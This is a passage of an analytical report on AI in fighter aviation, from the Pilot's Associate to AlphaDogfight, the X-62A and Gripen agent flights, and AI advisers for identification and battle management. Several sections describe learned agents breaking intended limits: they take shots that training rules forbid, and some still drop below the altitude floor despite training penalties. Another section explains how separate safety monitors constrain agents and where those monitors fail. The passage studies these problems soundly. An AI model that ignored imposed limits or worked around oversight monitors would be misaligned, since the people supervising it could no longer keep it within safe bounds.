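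An associate could operate communications, sensors, flight controls and even weapons if the pilot allowed it, unlike a system that only changed displays. Miller and Dorneich recall that pilots often refused to use an associate in realistic conditions unless they could control or override it. Aircrew said much the same at a 1994 workshop in Cambridge, the third in a series that began in 1988. *The Human-Electronic Crew* (Taylor and Reising, 1995) reports that aircrew would accept an electronic crew member if it gave them no surprises and they were always in charge.

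However, pilots would lose much of the benefit if they had to approve every action separately. The Pilot's Associate therefore included a Mission Support Tool, which let pilots choose before take-off which tasks to do themselves and which to give to the software at each stage of the mission. This resembles the briefing in which a pilot and a weapon systems officer agree who will do what.

Advance authorisation reduces the work in flight, but if the software takes over tasks as the pilot becomes busy, the pilot may not know whether the software is doing a particular job at a given moment. The developers recognised this problem in their paper for the 1990 workshop. Members of a human crew can also be unsure who is doing what, but they can resolve it by speaking or looking at each other. One group at the workshop noted that people communicate a great deal with a glance, which an electronic crew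 member could not do.

The developers also wrote principles for dividing control. The pilot was in charge, and controlling the associate had to take less effort than it saved. The pilot could approve a plan explicitly during the flight, approve it before the mission, or approve it implicitly by acting in a way that fitted it. Implicit approval was quick, but it made authority depend on the software inferring the pilot's intent correctly. A pilot who turned for another reason might appear to approve a plan he had never considered.

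The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate let the crew choose how much of an individual task the software would do. The copilot could report an enemy sighting, the software could prepare the report for the copilot's approval, or the software could send it alone. Pilots could also tell the system in flight that they did not intend to attack, so that it would stop trying to help them attack. But the 1998 simulation omitted automatic task allocation because of time and cost, so the pilots' willingness to leave the display changes on is weak evidence of how much authority they would have given the software over flying or weapons.

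### The British Cognitive Cockpit

The British Cognitive Cockpit made levels of authority central to its design. Robert Taylor, who had helped organise the workshops, called the scheme Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks. It had six levels:

| Level | Name | What the computer does | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Under command | Nothing | Does the whole task |
| 1 | At call | Advises when asked | Decides and acts |
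| 2 | Advisory | Offers advice unasked | Decides and acts |
| 3 | In support | Offers advice and acts if authorised | Approves the action |
| 4 | Direct support | Acts unless the pilot revokes the action | Watches and may revoke it |
| 5 | Automatic | Acts by itself | Can interrupt |

The pilot could set different levels for different tasks. For example, the computer might release decoys on its own at level 5, but need the pilot's approval to change the route, which was set to level 3. The important boundary is between levels 3 and 4, which matches McDaniel's distinction between consent and optional consent.

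The Cognitive Cockpit also monitored the pilot's body and brain activity, which most earlier associates had not done, partly because the sensors were not ready. The software might detect from these measurements that a pilot was overloaded, even when nothing in the mission plan suggested it, and could then simplify the displays or offer more help.

Miller and Dorneich point out that once the software takes over part of a task, the pilot's workload falls and these measurements may return to normal. If the software then hands the task back, the pilot may face the same overload again. High workload can also be appropriate, because some moments of a mission demand intense concentration. They therefore recommend combining the sensors with a model of the task. They describe the monitoring as part of the Cognitive Cockpit's design but report no test of whether it improved a pilot's performance.

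### French and German assistants

France's Electronic Copilot had a narrower role. It would present information and propose decisions, which the pilot could reject. Amalberti and Champigneux wanted the advice to suit the pilot's experience as well as the tactical situation, because a novice might not understand why an expert's solution was best. In 1990 the project was moving from a feasibility study to exploratory development, so it offers useful research on pilots but little evidence about a finished assistant.

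German engineers developed two cockpit assistants, CASSY and CAMA. *The Crew Assistant Military Aircraft CAMA* describes software that was meant to work out the crew's goals and interpret the flight in light of them. Like the Pilot's Associate, it would also try to detect the pilot's intent. The two projects had similar ideas of what an electronic crew member should do, but the description doesn't show how well CAMA did it.

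Engineers in different companies also often built the parts of these programmes' systems separately and tried to combine them at the end, which Miller and Dorneich say rarely worked. They estimate that the pilot's interface received 5% of the effort or less, although every error in the other parts reached the pilot through it. After brief experience with a real associate, pilots often changed their ideas about how they would use one. This is a reason for caution about the moderate ratings that the four pilots in IMPACT gave the Pilot's Associate without flying it.

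### Whether the programmes failed

Forecast International's *AUSA 2025 and AI Piloting* (2025), an article by two defence analysts, says that the Pilot's Associate did not work robustly enough in real-world situations. Its demonstrations took place in simulators, so it was never tested in a fighter. But it failed by the standard the Air Force set after the 1988 demonstration, when it hoped to put the system into aircraft within three years.

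The Good Science Project defends it as a success for DARPA because one of the project's aims was to find out which technologies were missing. That is a fair description of the aim, but meeting it is a weak test of success, because almost any ambitious project that runs into trouble will reveal something researchers do not yet know how to do.

Miller and Dorneich make the stronger claim that the F-22 was adopting technology from associate systems. Some transfer is plausible because Lockheed led work on both the Pilot's Associate and the F-22, but Miller and Dorneich cite a contractor's website and do not identify the technology. Even if a fighter can combine sensor data or rank threats, those functions may not have come from the Pilot's Associate, since engineers had other reasons to develop them.

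The associate's developers imagined software that would take control if the pilot was disabled and keep the aircraft safely in the mission until he recovered. Auto GCAS does only the most urgent part of this and doesn't have to estimate the pilot's goals. It came from work on preventing ground collisions rather than from work on associates. There is much less evidence that any fighter adopted the intent inference and flexible task sharing that distinguished an associate from ordinary automation.

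The Army and Boeing used the helicopter technology in further research, including work on crews directing drones. Some of the methods were also applied to oil refineries and home care for elderly people. These later uses show that the effort had some value, but not that an electronic crew member can replace a weapon systems officer.

Newer software has revived the idea. Forecast International compares the Pilot's Associate with AlphaMosaic, a battle-management system from the American contractor Leidos that also uses several cooperating programs. Leidos has demonstrated it on the F-15EX and hopes to field it in 2027. The analysts advise limiting such systems to roles that developers have clearly specified and tested. The Navy's planning software supports that advice, because its role was limited and its users tried it on real data from the start.

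## AI agents flying fighters in simulation and in the air

The Pilot's Associate could advise only on situations that engineers had described in rules. With reinforcement learning, an agent could instead practise against simulated opponents and keep whatever worked. DARPA began the Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to develop agents that pilots would trust in a fight. In August 2020 it held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which agents flew simulated F-16s against one another and then against an experienced pilot (DARPA, *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023).

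### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA chose eight finalists for its AlphaDogfight Trials. Their methods ranged from hand-written rules to software that learned the whole task. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the contest and Lockheed Martin's agent. Each fight put one F-16 against another within visual range for up to 300 simulated seconds.

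The simulation had no bullets. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was inside a two-degree cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was:

(3,000 − d) ÷ 2,500

This gives 1 at 500 feet, 0.4 at 2,000 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost if it took too much damage or dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet.

On the last day, the four best teams' agents competed in a knockout tournament and could also fight a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. Heron Systems won the tournament. According to the Joint Air Power Competence Centre article, its agent beat the pilot in every fight, and did so faster than it had beaten the other agents. Lockheed's agent, which came second, also beat the pilot, 5–0.

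### How Lockheed's agent chose a manoeuvre

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is the rule that turns the agent's information into an action. Lockheed's agent had three policies that could each fly the aircraft, setting the control surfaces and throttle 50 times a second. All three were neural networks, and Pope and colleagues trained each with a different reward.

| Policy | What its reward encouraged | Resulting behaviour |
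|---|---|---|
| Control zone | Getting behind the opponent and staying there | Manoeuvres for a position the opponent cannot easily escape |
| Aggressive shooter | Hitting from close range, where damage is greatest | Takes damaging shots that may leave it exposed |
| Conservative shooter | Hitting from any range | Keeps the opponent in its sights, even for small gains |

Another neural network, the policy selector, chose ten times a second which policy would control the aircraft. Its reward depended mostly on damage given and received, much like the contest's scoring. It could use the control-zone policy to get behind an opponent and then switch to a shooter policy. Against each test opponent, this combination won at least as often as the best single policy.

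Pilots helped to define the reward for reaching the control zone, a fighter pilots' term for a cone-shaped region behind an aircraft. The shooters' rewards did not depend on which way the opponent was facing, so the shooters learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

The agent began with easy scripted opponents. Once it was winning more than half its fights, it also faced harder opponents, including earlier versions of itself. It fought the hardest ones most often. Training took up to a month for each flying policy and up to a week for the selector.

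Some training choices had unintended effects. To give the shooters more practice with the opponent in range, Pope and colleagues multiplied both aircraft's health by ten. They suspect this taught the agent to value its next position over immediate damage. In the final, the agent tended to break off inside 800 feet while Heron's agent kept attacking. Pope and colleagues also hadn't given their agent information about the opponent's health, so it sometimes let a nearly beaten opponent escape.

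### What the 5–0 result measured

The simulator gave the agents the opponent's exact position, speed, attitude and rate of turn. The pilot had to follow the opponent by eye in a virtual-reality headset, although an icon pointed towards it when it was out of view. In a real fight, an agent would need sensors to find the opponent and software to estimate its movements.

The agents could also take head-on gun shots. US Air Force training rules forbid these because the aircraft may collide, so pilots have little chance to practise them. Defense News reports that the agents had not yet learned to follow training rules, or even the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. Neither side could die in the simulator, so trading head-on fire was less risky than it would be in the air. Pope and colleagues thought their more cautious agent might suit real tactics better than its tournament result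 suggested.

The simulator helped the pilot in one way, because a hard turn could not make the pilot black out. In a real fight, that risk would have given an agent an advantage, at least if its own aircraft had nobody aboard.

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, attributed such results mainly to reaction time. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* quotes him telling a forum in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely" in the test as DARPA had structured it. He said that the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act and the AI a microsecond. But Lockheed's agent changed its commands every 0.02 seconds, far slower than a microsecond though still about ten times as fast as a simple human reaction. It is unclear how much even this smaller advantage mattered in AlphaDogfight, because the agents also had better data and took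 shots that the pilot had trained to avoid.

The 5–0 result is good evidence that a trained AI agent can fly a simulated F-16 well enough to beat an expert at a narrowly defined task. But it rests on five fights against one pilot in an unfamiliar setting, so it is a weak basis for predicting how such an agent would do in combat.

### From the simulator to the X-62A

DARPA had planned to try the agents on small-scale aircraft next. It skipped that step, saving a year or more, because the US Air Force Test Pilot School had a suitable full-size jet, the X-62A. This jet, also called VISTA, is a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Engineers had recently fitted it with a system for autonomous control.

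In December 2022, EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory each flew their AI agents on the X-62 VISTA. The opponents and weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot aboard could take back control. Lockheed Martin's release *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) gives a total of more than 17 hours under AI control for these early flights.

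Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, told DARPA that the flights raised no major issues but differed in some ways from the simulations, without saying how. In general, a simulator may inaccurately model how the air flows around a jet, how quickly its controls respond or how long data takes to arrive. In a dogfight, a delay of a tenth of a second could make an agent miss its shot completely, because a jet turning at 20 degrees a second swings its nose through the whole two-degree AlphaDogfight cone in that time.

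Pope and colleagues had met a version of this problem in simulation. Given the same inputs, the same neural network produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different types of graphics processor. These differences built up 50 times a second and sometimes turned a win into a loss. Rounding the network's inputs and outputs made its behaviour more consistent. Flight brings much larger differences, such as those caused by gusts of wind, which rounding cannot remove.

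Engineers therefore kept revising the software during the test program. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the team made 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). They could upload some changes while the jet was in the air. This let them correct problems quickly, but it also means that the 21 flights tested a series of different agents, so a safe flight with one version is only partial evidence that the next is safe.

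### The 2023 fights with a crewed F-16

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. Over two weeks, the testers moved from defensive manoeuvres to offensive ones and then to nose-to-nose passes. Some fights began with the AI at a disadvantage. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

The aircraft were probably closing at that speed, and would have covered 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. The test pilot cited earlier estimated that an alert fighter pilot takes about 1.5 seconds to react to the ground. The two pilots aboard the X-62A therefore could not have waited until the aircraft were 2,000 feet apart to decide whether they would collide. They had to rely on the rules of the test, the pilot of the other aircraft and the agent keeping its distance.

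Neither of them had to take over during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but there were few flights. Even if all 21 flights had included dogfights, there would have been about an 11% chance of missing a fault that forced a takeover on one flight in ten.

Hefron and Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the school, declined to tell reporters how often the AI had won. Hefron said the purpose was to show that the team could test such agents safely, which is a legitimate aim. There may be good military reasons to keep the score secret, but without it nobody outside the programme can say whether an agent that beat a pilot in the simulator could also beat one in the air.

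*An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) describes a later flight that Copp witnessed. Kendall sat in the front seat while the X-62A and a crewed F-16 raced within 1,000 feet of each other. The X-62A reached more than 550 miles an hour and pulled 5 g. Pilots had flown about two dozen similar flights since September 2023. Copp writes that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots, but she gives no numbers. With people aboard, the agent can't pull more g than they can safely bear, which removes one of its supposed advantages.

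### Evading simulated missiles

In 2025, the Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin's advanced-development division, Skunk Works, took on the narrower task of training agents to avoid surface-to-air missiles, in a project called HAVE REMY. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* compares the idea to Auto GCAS, but for avoiding missiles instead of the ground.

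According to Aerospace America, the agents learned in simplified simulations whose conditions varied at random. This variation discourages an agent from relying on details of the simulation that may be wrong. If the simulated jet responds a little faster in one run and a little slower in the next, only a manoeuvre that works in both will consistently earn a high reward.

In the flight tests, pilots took off in the X-62A and used a tablet to hand control to the AI, according to SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'*. The system then received a simulated missile warning and manoeuvred without pilot input, though the pilot could take over if necessary. OJ Sanchez, then head of Skunk Works, told Defense One (2026) that the aircraft's response had been tactically appropriate.

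Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* reports more than 100 test points and claims that the agents' skills transferred well from simulation to flight. A test point is one planned condition or manoeuvre, so the total indicates how much the students tested, not how many missiles would have missed. Engineers could reproduce the agent's behaviour in simulation and prepare updates within hours. This is useful evidence that their simulator matched the conditions they flew, but a real missile and its operators might do something the simulator left out.

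Like Auto GCAS, the system may have to act before the pilot can approve, and it releases no weapon. But a missile changes course as the jet does, so no single manoeuvre is nearly always right. A false alarm also does more harm, since a violent turn may spoil an attack or carry the jet towards another threat. Such flying may also leave the pilot unwell and less able to take back control. Wang, who took part in the tests, described one flight to Aerospace America as "extremely nauseating".

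### Centaur in the Gripen E

Sweden tested an agent in simulated combat beyond visual range, where finding and tracking the opponent matters more than turning tightly. The manufacturer Saab and Helsing, a European defence company, made three flights in a Gripen E fighter in May and June 2025. According to Saab's announcement, reproduced in Joint Forces News' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (2025), control of the aircraft passed to Helsing's agent, Centaur, which manoeuvred by itself and cued the pilot to fire.

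Centaur used the Gripen's own sensors, and a safety pilot could take back control at any time, according to Helsing (2025). On the third flight it faced a real Gripen D, according to Breaking Defense, citing Saab's statement. That flight was a harder test of sensing than AlphaDogfight because the agent had to use a real aircraft's data about a real target.

The testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle between the aircraft. They also disabled the command-and-control data, according to the announcement in Canadian Defence Review's *Saab achieves AI milestone with Gripen E*. This partly tests what happens when an enemy cuts off communications, but it does not test deception, because a false data feed is harder to recognise than a missing one.

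Helsing claims that Centaur offers "human-level capabilities" for controlling an aircraft on complex missions, after gaining decades of simulated experience in as little as 24 hours. Three flights are far too few to establish human-level capability. The amount of simulated practice is not strong evidence either, because an agent can repeat the same unrealistic situation millions of times.

Saab has since flown its own agent. In *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*, Singsit (2026) reported in November that the agent had controlled a Gripen E during simulated long-range combat. Flying a second agent in the same type of jet supports Saab's claim that the Gripen can accept new software easily, but it doesn't show whether either agent fights well.

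### A real sensor and a modified fighter fleet

In April 2026, the Test Pilot School's HAVE HEAT project gave an AI agent data from a real infrared sensor on the X-62A. The jet carried a Legion Pod, which detects the heat of other aircraft. The pod tracked a T-38 training jet, and the agent used the pod's data to fly the X-62A into position for an intercept. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights.

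Using an infrared sensor to track targets addresses one of the main criticisms of AlphaDogfight. The sensor shows a target's direction well but, unlike radar, does not measure its distance directly, so the software has to work with less complete information. Lockheed Martin contrasts this with earlier AI tests that relied on simulated target data.

The release gives the number of successes, 27, but not the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown. It also omits whether the T-38 tried to escape or hide. If the trainer flew a predictable course, the attempts tested whether the sensor and agent could work together, but not whether they could fight an opponent trying to break contact.

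The US Air Force has also begun to extend this work beyond its single X-62A through a programme called VENOM, which has modified a group of ordinary F-16s so that an agent can control them. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that test flights began in June 2026 and that an agent took control in flight the following month. According to DARPA (2026), the kit fitted to the jets includes a switch that lets the pilot change between human and AI control. It also connects to the sensors and leaves the jet's core software unchanged.

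More aircraft should allow many more tests. DARPA plans to use the fleet in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme to test agents in combat beyond visual range and with several aircraft at once. The programme is also preparing pilots to command uncrewed wingmen. The first flights show only that the modification works well enough for testing to begin.

| Test | Who sensed | Who flew | Who decided | Who could intervene | Published results |
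|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Simulator supplied exact data | Agent | Agent | No safety pilot | 5–0 score, training method and tournament result |
| X-62A against F-16, 2023 | Source of target data not announced | Agent | Testers set up fights; agent chose manoeuvres | Two pilots aboard | No takeovers in the dogfights; score withheld |
| HAVE REMY, 2025 | Simulated missile warning | Agent | Agent chose how to evade | Pilots aboard | More than 100 test points |
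| Gripen E with Centaur, 2025 | Gripen's sensors | Agent | Agent manoeuvred and cued the pilot to fire | Safety pilot | Three flights completed |
| HAVE HEAT, 2026 | Infrared pod | Agent | Testers chose the target; agent chose the path | Safety pilots, as on earlier X-62A flights | 27 intercepts; attempts not given |
| VENOM F-16s, 2026 | Kit connects to the jet's sensors | Agent or pilot | Testers set the objectives | Pilot, using a switch | First AI-controlled flights |

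In every row, an agent could fly the aircraft, but people made most of the decisions before take-off. They chose the opponent, the airspace and the purpose of the flight. Only the Gripen account mentions an agent advising the pilot to fire.

### How separate software limits an agent

One way to keep an agent within safe limits is to penalise it in training. Pope and colleagues did this to stop their agent from flying too low. At a height of h feet, the penalty was:

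−4 × [1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(h − 1,300) ÷ 20))]

The penalty is close to zero at 1,400 feet, −2 at 1,300 and almost −4 at 1,200, which gave the agent a strong incentive to turn back before it reached the 1,000-foot floor. Pope and colleagues evaluated 13 versions of the agent, all built from policies trained with this penalty. Ten of them still dropped below the floor at least once in 300 fights, and one did so seven times.

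The contest version did better, with no such failures in 300 fights, but an agent that fails on average once in every 200 fights would still have a clean run of that length about 22% of the time. A penalty makes an agent less likely to take an action but does not rule it out.

Separate software can enforce the limit instead. In a common design, a monitor sits between the agent and the controls and works as follows:

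1. The agent proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the command would take the aircraft.
3. It checks whether a recovery manoeuvre could still keep the aircraft within its limits from there.
4. If so, it lets the command through. Otherwise it carries out the recovery and returns control to the agent afterwards.

Suppose the limit is a minimum height and the jet is diving at 30 degrees and 500 knots. A 5 g pull-up loses about 230 metres, as calculated earlier for Auto GCAS. If the jet needs another half-second to begin the pull-up, it loses a further 64 metres. The monitor must therefore act 294 metres above the limit, plus a margin for error. Engineers can check this calculation without understanding how the neural network chose to dive.

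A monitor with a few fixed rules is useful for learned agents because it is much easier to examine than a complex neural network. Nobody can yet prove that such a network will behave safely in every situation, and the Defense Department, quoted by DefenseScoop, acknowledged that the X-62A tests came before formal methods of verifying such software. The fly-by-wire computers in some fighters already work like this monitor, overriding a pilot who would exceed certain aerodynamic limits.

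The Test Pilot School tried enhanced safety rules of this general kind in April 2026, in the HAVE HOLIDAYS project. Kohler explains in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the rules were meant to stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its users. The same project put another company's agent on the jet. Shared limits would be especially valuable there because testers could change agents without having to trust each new one completely. Kohler does not report how often the rules intervened.

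A monitor can protect only against dangers that its designers have specified and its sensors can detect. It can calculate the distance to a fixed floor quite reliably, but the distance to another fighter depends on where that fighter is and what its pilot does next. In a nose-to-nose pass at 1,200 miles an hour, a half-second error amounts to 880 feet. A monitor that allows for every possible turn will interrupt many legitimate manoeuvres, but one built on the assumption that the other pilot will behave predictably may act too late.

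The monitor's limits can also conflict. A climb that avoids the ground may lead towards another aircraft, so the monitor needs a rule for which limit takes priority. An agent trained without the monitor may also respond poorly when the monitor replaces its commands.

Rules about weapons are harder still. The Defense Department's account lists clear avenues of fire among the requirements that the X-62A team trained and tested. Software can block a shot when a known friendly aircraft is in the way, but not when a friendly aircraft is missing from its data or misidentified as an enemy. This kind of monitor also cannot make an agent good at fighting, so an agent could stay within every limit and still lose.

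### From test flights to combat

The tests have become steadily more realistic. Within six years, agents went from using perfect data in a simulator to controlling real fighters and following a real target with an infrared sensor. Critics can no longer fairly dismiss the work as a computer game, as they could in 2020. AlphaDogfight used a rack of computers and servers too large for a fighter, as the Joint Air Power Competence Centre article pointed out, but agents were flying aboard the X-62A within months of the article's publication.

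The opponents have improved less. HAVE REMY used simulated missiles, HAVE HEAT used a training jet that may not have tried to escape, and the pilot who flew against the X-62A in 2023 followed a test plan that built up gradually for safety. Combat pilots look for an opponent's habits and exploit them. If an agent always breaks off at 800 feet, as Lockheed's did in 2020, a human pilot might notice after a few fights and take advantage of it. A short series of planned engagements gives pilots little chance to find and exploit such habits.

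Deception is a larger gap. Enemies can jam radar, release decoys or send false signals, and an agent trained on accurate data may confidently follow a false target. The Gripen tests removed one source of information, and HAVE HEAT used a sensor that radar jamming does not affect. Neither announcement describes an opponent that tried to mislead the agent. Valpiani, by then a DARPA programme manager, said in July 2026 that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform and whether it could be trusted in the confusion of war.

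Nearly all of the evidence since 2020 comes from organisations that built, bought or tested the agents, and they have published successes more readily than failures. Secrecy may explain this, so missing scores do not mean that the agents did badly. But a useful estimate of combat performance would require the number of engagements, the failures and takeovers, and the results against several pilots who were free to change their tactics.

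The flights also provide little evidence of whether an agent reduces the work of the person aboard. Under Air Combat Evolution, the pilot was meant to manage the wider battle while the AI flew, and researchers have measured how much pilots trusted it to fly. In the 2023 dogfights, however, two pilots in the X-62A watched the agent and switched between versions of it, whereas an ordinary F-16 needs only one person to fly it.

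## AI advice to pilots in recent trials

AI advisers leave the flying to the pilot. Recent trials have each tested an adviser on one part of the job that associate systems were meant to do, such as identifying contacts, suggesting plans or looking up information. Advice about contacts depends on the picture of the surrounding airspace, which in a modern fighter comes from sensor fusion.

### How detections become a track

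Fusion software merges the detections of each object into one *track*, a record of where the object is, how it is moving, what it probably is and how certain that identification is. Suppose a jet's radar detects something 50 kilometres ahead, its infrared sensor picks up heat from nearly the same direction, and its radio receivers pick up a radar signal from somewhere near both. The software typically works in four steps:

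1. **Association.** It checks whether the detections are close enough together to come from one object, given the usual error of each sensor.
2. **Position.** It combines the measurements and gives more weight to the precise ones. At 50 kilometres, a direction error of 1 degree from the radar amounts to about 870 metres, while an error of 0.1 degrees from the infrared sensor amounts to 87. The track therefore takes its distance from the radar and its direction mostly from the infrared sensor.
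3. **Identity.** It compares the radar signal, the object's speed and any transponder reply with what each type of aircraft would produce, then updates the probability of each type.
4. **Display.** It shows the pilot one symbol instead of three.

A mistake in the first step can last for the rest of the flight. If a friendly and an enemy aircraft fly close together, the software may attach the enemy's radar signal to the friendly aircraft's track. Later radar and infrared detections will keep the track's position accurate but contain little that could correct its identity, so the pilot has a steady, precise track with the wrong label.

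Data links can make a mistaken identification look more certain. Suppose a contact has a 20% chance of being hostile, and the jet's software then links it to a signal that a hostile aircraft is ten times as likely to emit as any other aircraft. The odds that it is hostile rise from 1:4 to 10:4, or 71%. If the jet sends this identification to a wingman, and the wingman's software sends it back as a separate report, the first jet may count the same signal twice. That would raise the odds to 100:4, or 96%, without any new evidence.

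### The F-35 identification test

In February, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced a test flight of an F-35 with a machine-learning model inside its sensor fusion system. The F-35 already had sensor fusion, as Army Recognition's *U.S. Tests AI Integration on F-35 Fighters* notes, but the model was an addition. The company flew the test, called Project Overwatch, from Nellis Air Force Base. When the identity of an emitter (a source of radar or radio signals) was ambiguous, the model chose one and showed the pilot an "independent" identification.

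"Independent" presumably means separate from the existing software's identification. But if the two identifications are based on the same received signal, both may be wrong in the same way. Their agreement should therefore reassure a pilot less than a look through a different sensor, such as the targeting pod that Hester used in April 2024.

The model learned only between flights. Engineers used an automated tool to label new emitters, retrained the model within minutes and loaded the new version for the next flight. This could be valuable in a war, when an enemy may switch on a radar that nobody has recorded before. But a wrong label could spread to every jet that loads the update. Machine-learning models also sometimes get worse at familiar categories when they learn a new one, so engineers would need to retest the model on the old emitters. Lockheed Martin describes no such retest and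 does not report how the updated model performed.

Lockheed Martin published no accuracy figure. Its release also omits how many emitters the model identified, how many it got wrong and how the existing software classified the same signals. The company claims that the model helped pilots decide faster, but gives no times. It plans to expand the training to improve reliability and accuracy, which may be difficult. Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026) notes that good training data is scarce because unfriendly countries hide what their aircraft can do.

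The test is therefore good evidence that a model can run inside the F-35's fusion system and deliver a result in flight, but no evidence that the result was right more often than before. For now, the pilot reviews the identification and is responsible for the decision, according to The Jerusalem Post.

### Rare enemies and false alarms

A highly accurate classifier could still mislead a pilot, because the reliability of a "hostile" label depends on what share of contacts are hostile. Suppose that enemies are rare, as they were over Vietnam, and that 20 of 1,000 contacts are hostile. A classifier that recognises 95% of the hostile contacts and wrongly labels 5% of the others as hostile would label 68 contacts hostile, and 49 of those labels would be wrong.

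| | Labelled hostile | Not labelled hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Not hostile | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 contacts with a hostile label are hostile, or 28%. In general, if p is the share of contacts that are hostile, s the share of hostile contacts that the classifier recognises and f the share of other contacts that it mislabels, the probability that a hostile label is right is:

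p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

If half of the contacts were hostile, about 95% of the same classifier's hostile labels would be correct.

A second check helps a great deal if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If the pilot examines the 68 contacts labelled hostile with another sensor that is equally accurate, about 18 of the 19 hostile aircraft keep the label, as do two or three of the 49 that were mislabelled. A hostile label is then right 88% of the time. If the second check relies on the same radio signal as the first, it may repeat all 49 mistakes.

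A display that put "95%" beside a hostile symbol would be dangerous, because a pilot could easily mistake the classifier's general accuracy for the probability that this contact is an enemy. The pilot needs that probability, which takes into account how common hostile aircraft are in the area. It should be calibrated, so that about 70% of the contacts shown as 70% likely to be hostile turn out to be hostile. The display should also show which sensors support the identification, how old their evidence is and the next most likely identity. When the evidence is weak, it should label the contact "unknown".

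A pilot in a hard turn can't read all the details behind an identification. The display could show a solid outline when two independent sensors support the identification and a broken outline when only one does, with the details available on request. The estimate of how many enemies to expect can also be wrong. If planners expect none, software that follows their estimate will discount good evidence of a real enemy.

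### Starsage's spoken reports

Pilots also learn much of what is happening around them from air battle managers, who watch radar and other sensors, usually from the ground, and tell pilots by radio where to go and what is ahead of them. In an August 2025 test by the US Air Force and Navy, pilots of F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s got this help from Starsage, a system made by the American company Raft (Semafor, *US fighter pilots try taking directions from AI for the first time*, 2025).

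After the pilots checked in, Starsage compared their reports with the day's orders and told them that enough aircraft were airborne for the mission to go ahead. When pilots later asked about threats, it gave a picture call (a brief description of the enemy formations) that reported a single group of five aircraft. Fox News' *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon’s groundbreaking test* adds that a human battle manager monitored each scenario and that pilots could tell Starsage to bring in a person.

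The exercise mainly tested whether pilots could talk to Starsage and get a usable answer, because the software's sensor feed was simulated and it did not have to find five aircraft among birds, clouds and jamming. Fox News does not report how many calls Starsage made, how many were correct or how often the human battle manager stepped in.

The performance claims come from Raft. Its chief executive, Shubhi Mishra, told Fox News that Starsage improves accuracy and cuts some decisions from minutes to seconds. Defense and Munitions reports a claim that, in a separate Air Force event, the system had a 99% success rate in identifying and responding to hostile formations in under two seconds. Without the number of false alarms, the success rate alone doesn't establish how often a warning is correct. None of these accounts includes an independent measurement.

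Mishra's strongest point is that each pilot could have their own Starsage agent and would not have to wait for an answer, whereas one battle manager serves several pilots. But spoken advice takes several seconds to hear, and if the agents share a radio channel, their messages could block one another. Mishra also argued that Starsage could have prevented the 2025 collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington. Investigators found that the helicopter's pilots never heard an instruction to pass behind the airliner because another transmission had blocked it. A spoken message from Starsage on the same channel could also have been blocked.

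### Plans in seconds: the DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published many more figures on AI advice to battle managers than on AI advice to pilots. In its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software companies spend about two weeks in Las Vegas writing AI tools for one kind of decision. Battle managers then try the tools in a simulated battle.

In April 2025, the battle managers worked through one scenario without the tools and then similar ones with them. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the service's own account, reports that the average decision time fell sevenfold. The tools generated three times as many valid solutions, with about as many errors as people made. Because the managers always used the tools second, practice may explain part of the gain, though probably not most of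 it.

The second experiment, in July 2025, was about choosing weapons for targets. People produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software made plans 400 times as fast. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, puts the figure at 16 times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Neither article explains the difference, but the lower figure may include the time people took to choose among the plans.

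Some of the AI plans would not have worked, but the Air Force did not say what share overall. About 70% of the recommendations from one company's tool were valid. Ohlund said that one correction to the algorithm would have raised that figure above 90%, and that the software's error rates were similar to people's.

Speed makes those errors harder to manage. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 30% were invalid, a battle manager would have three minutes per problem to choose among 300 options, about 90 of them flawed. The tools ranked their recommendations, so nobody had to read all 300, but the Air Force has not published how often the top-ranked option was sound.

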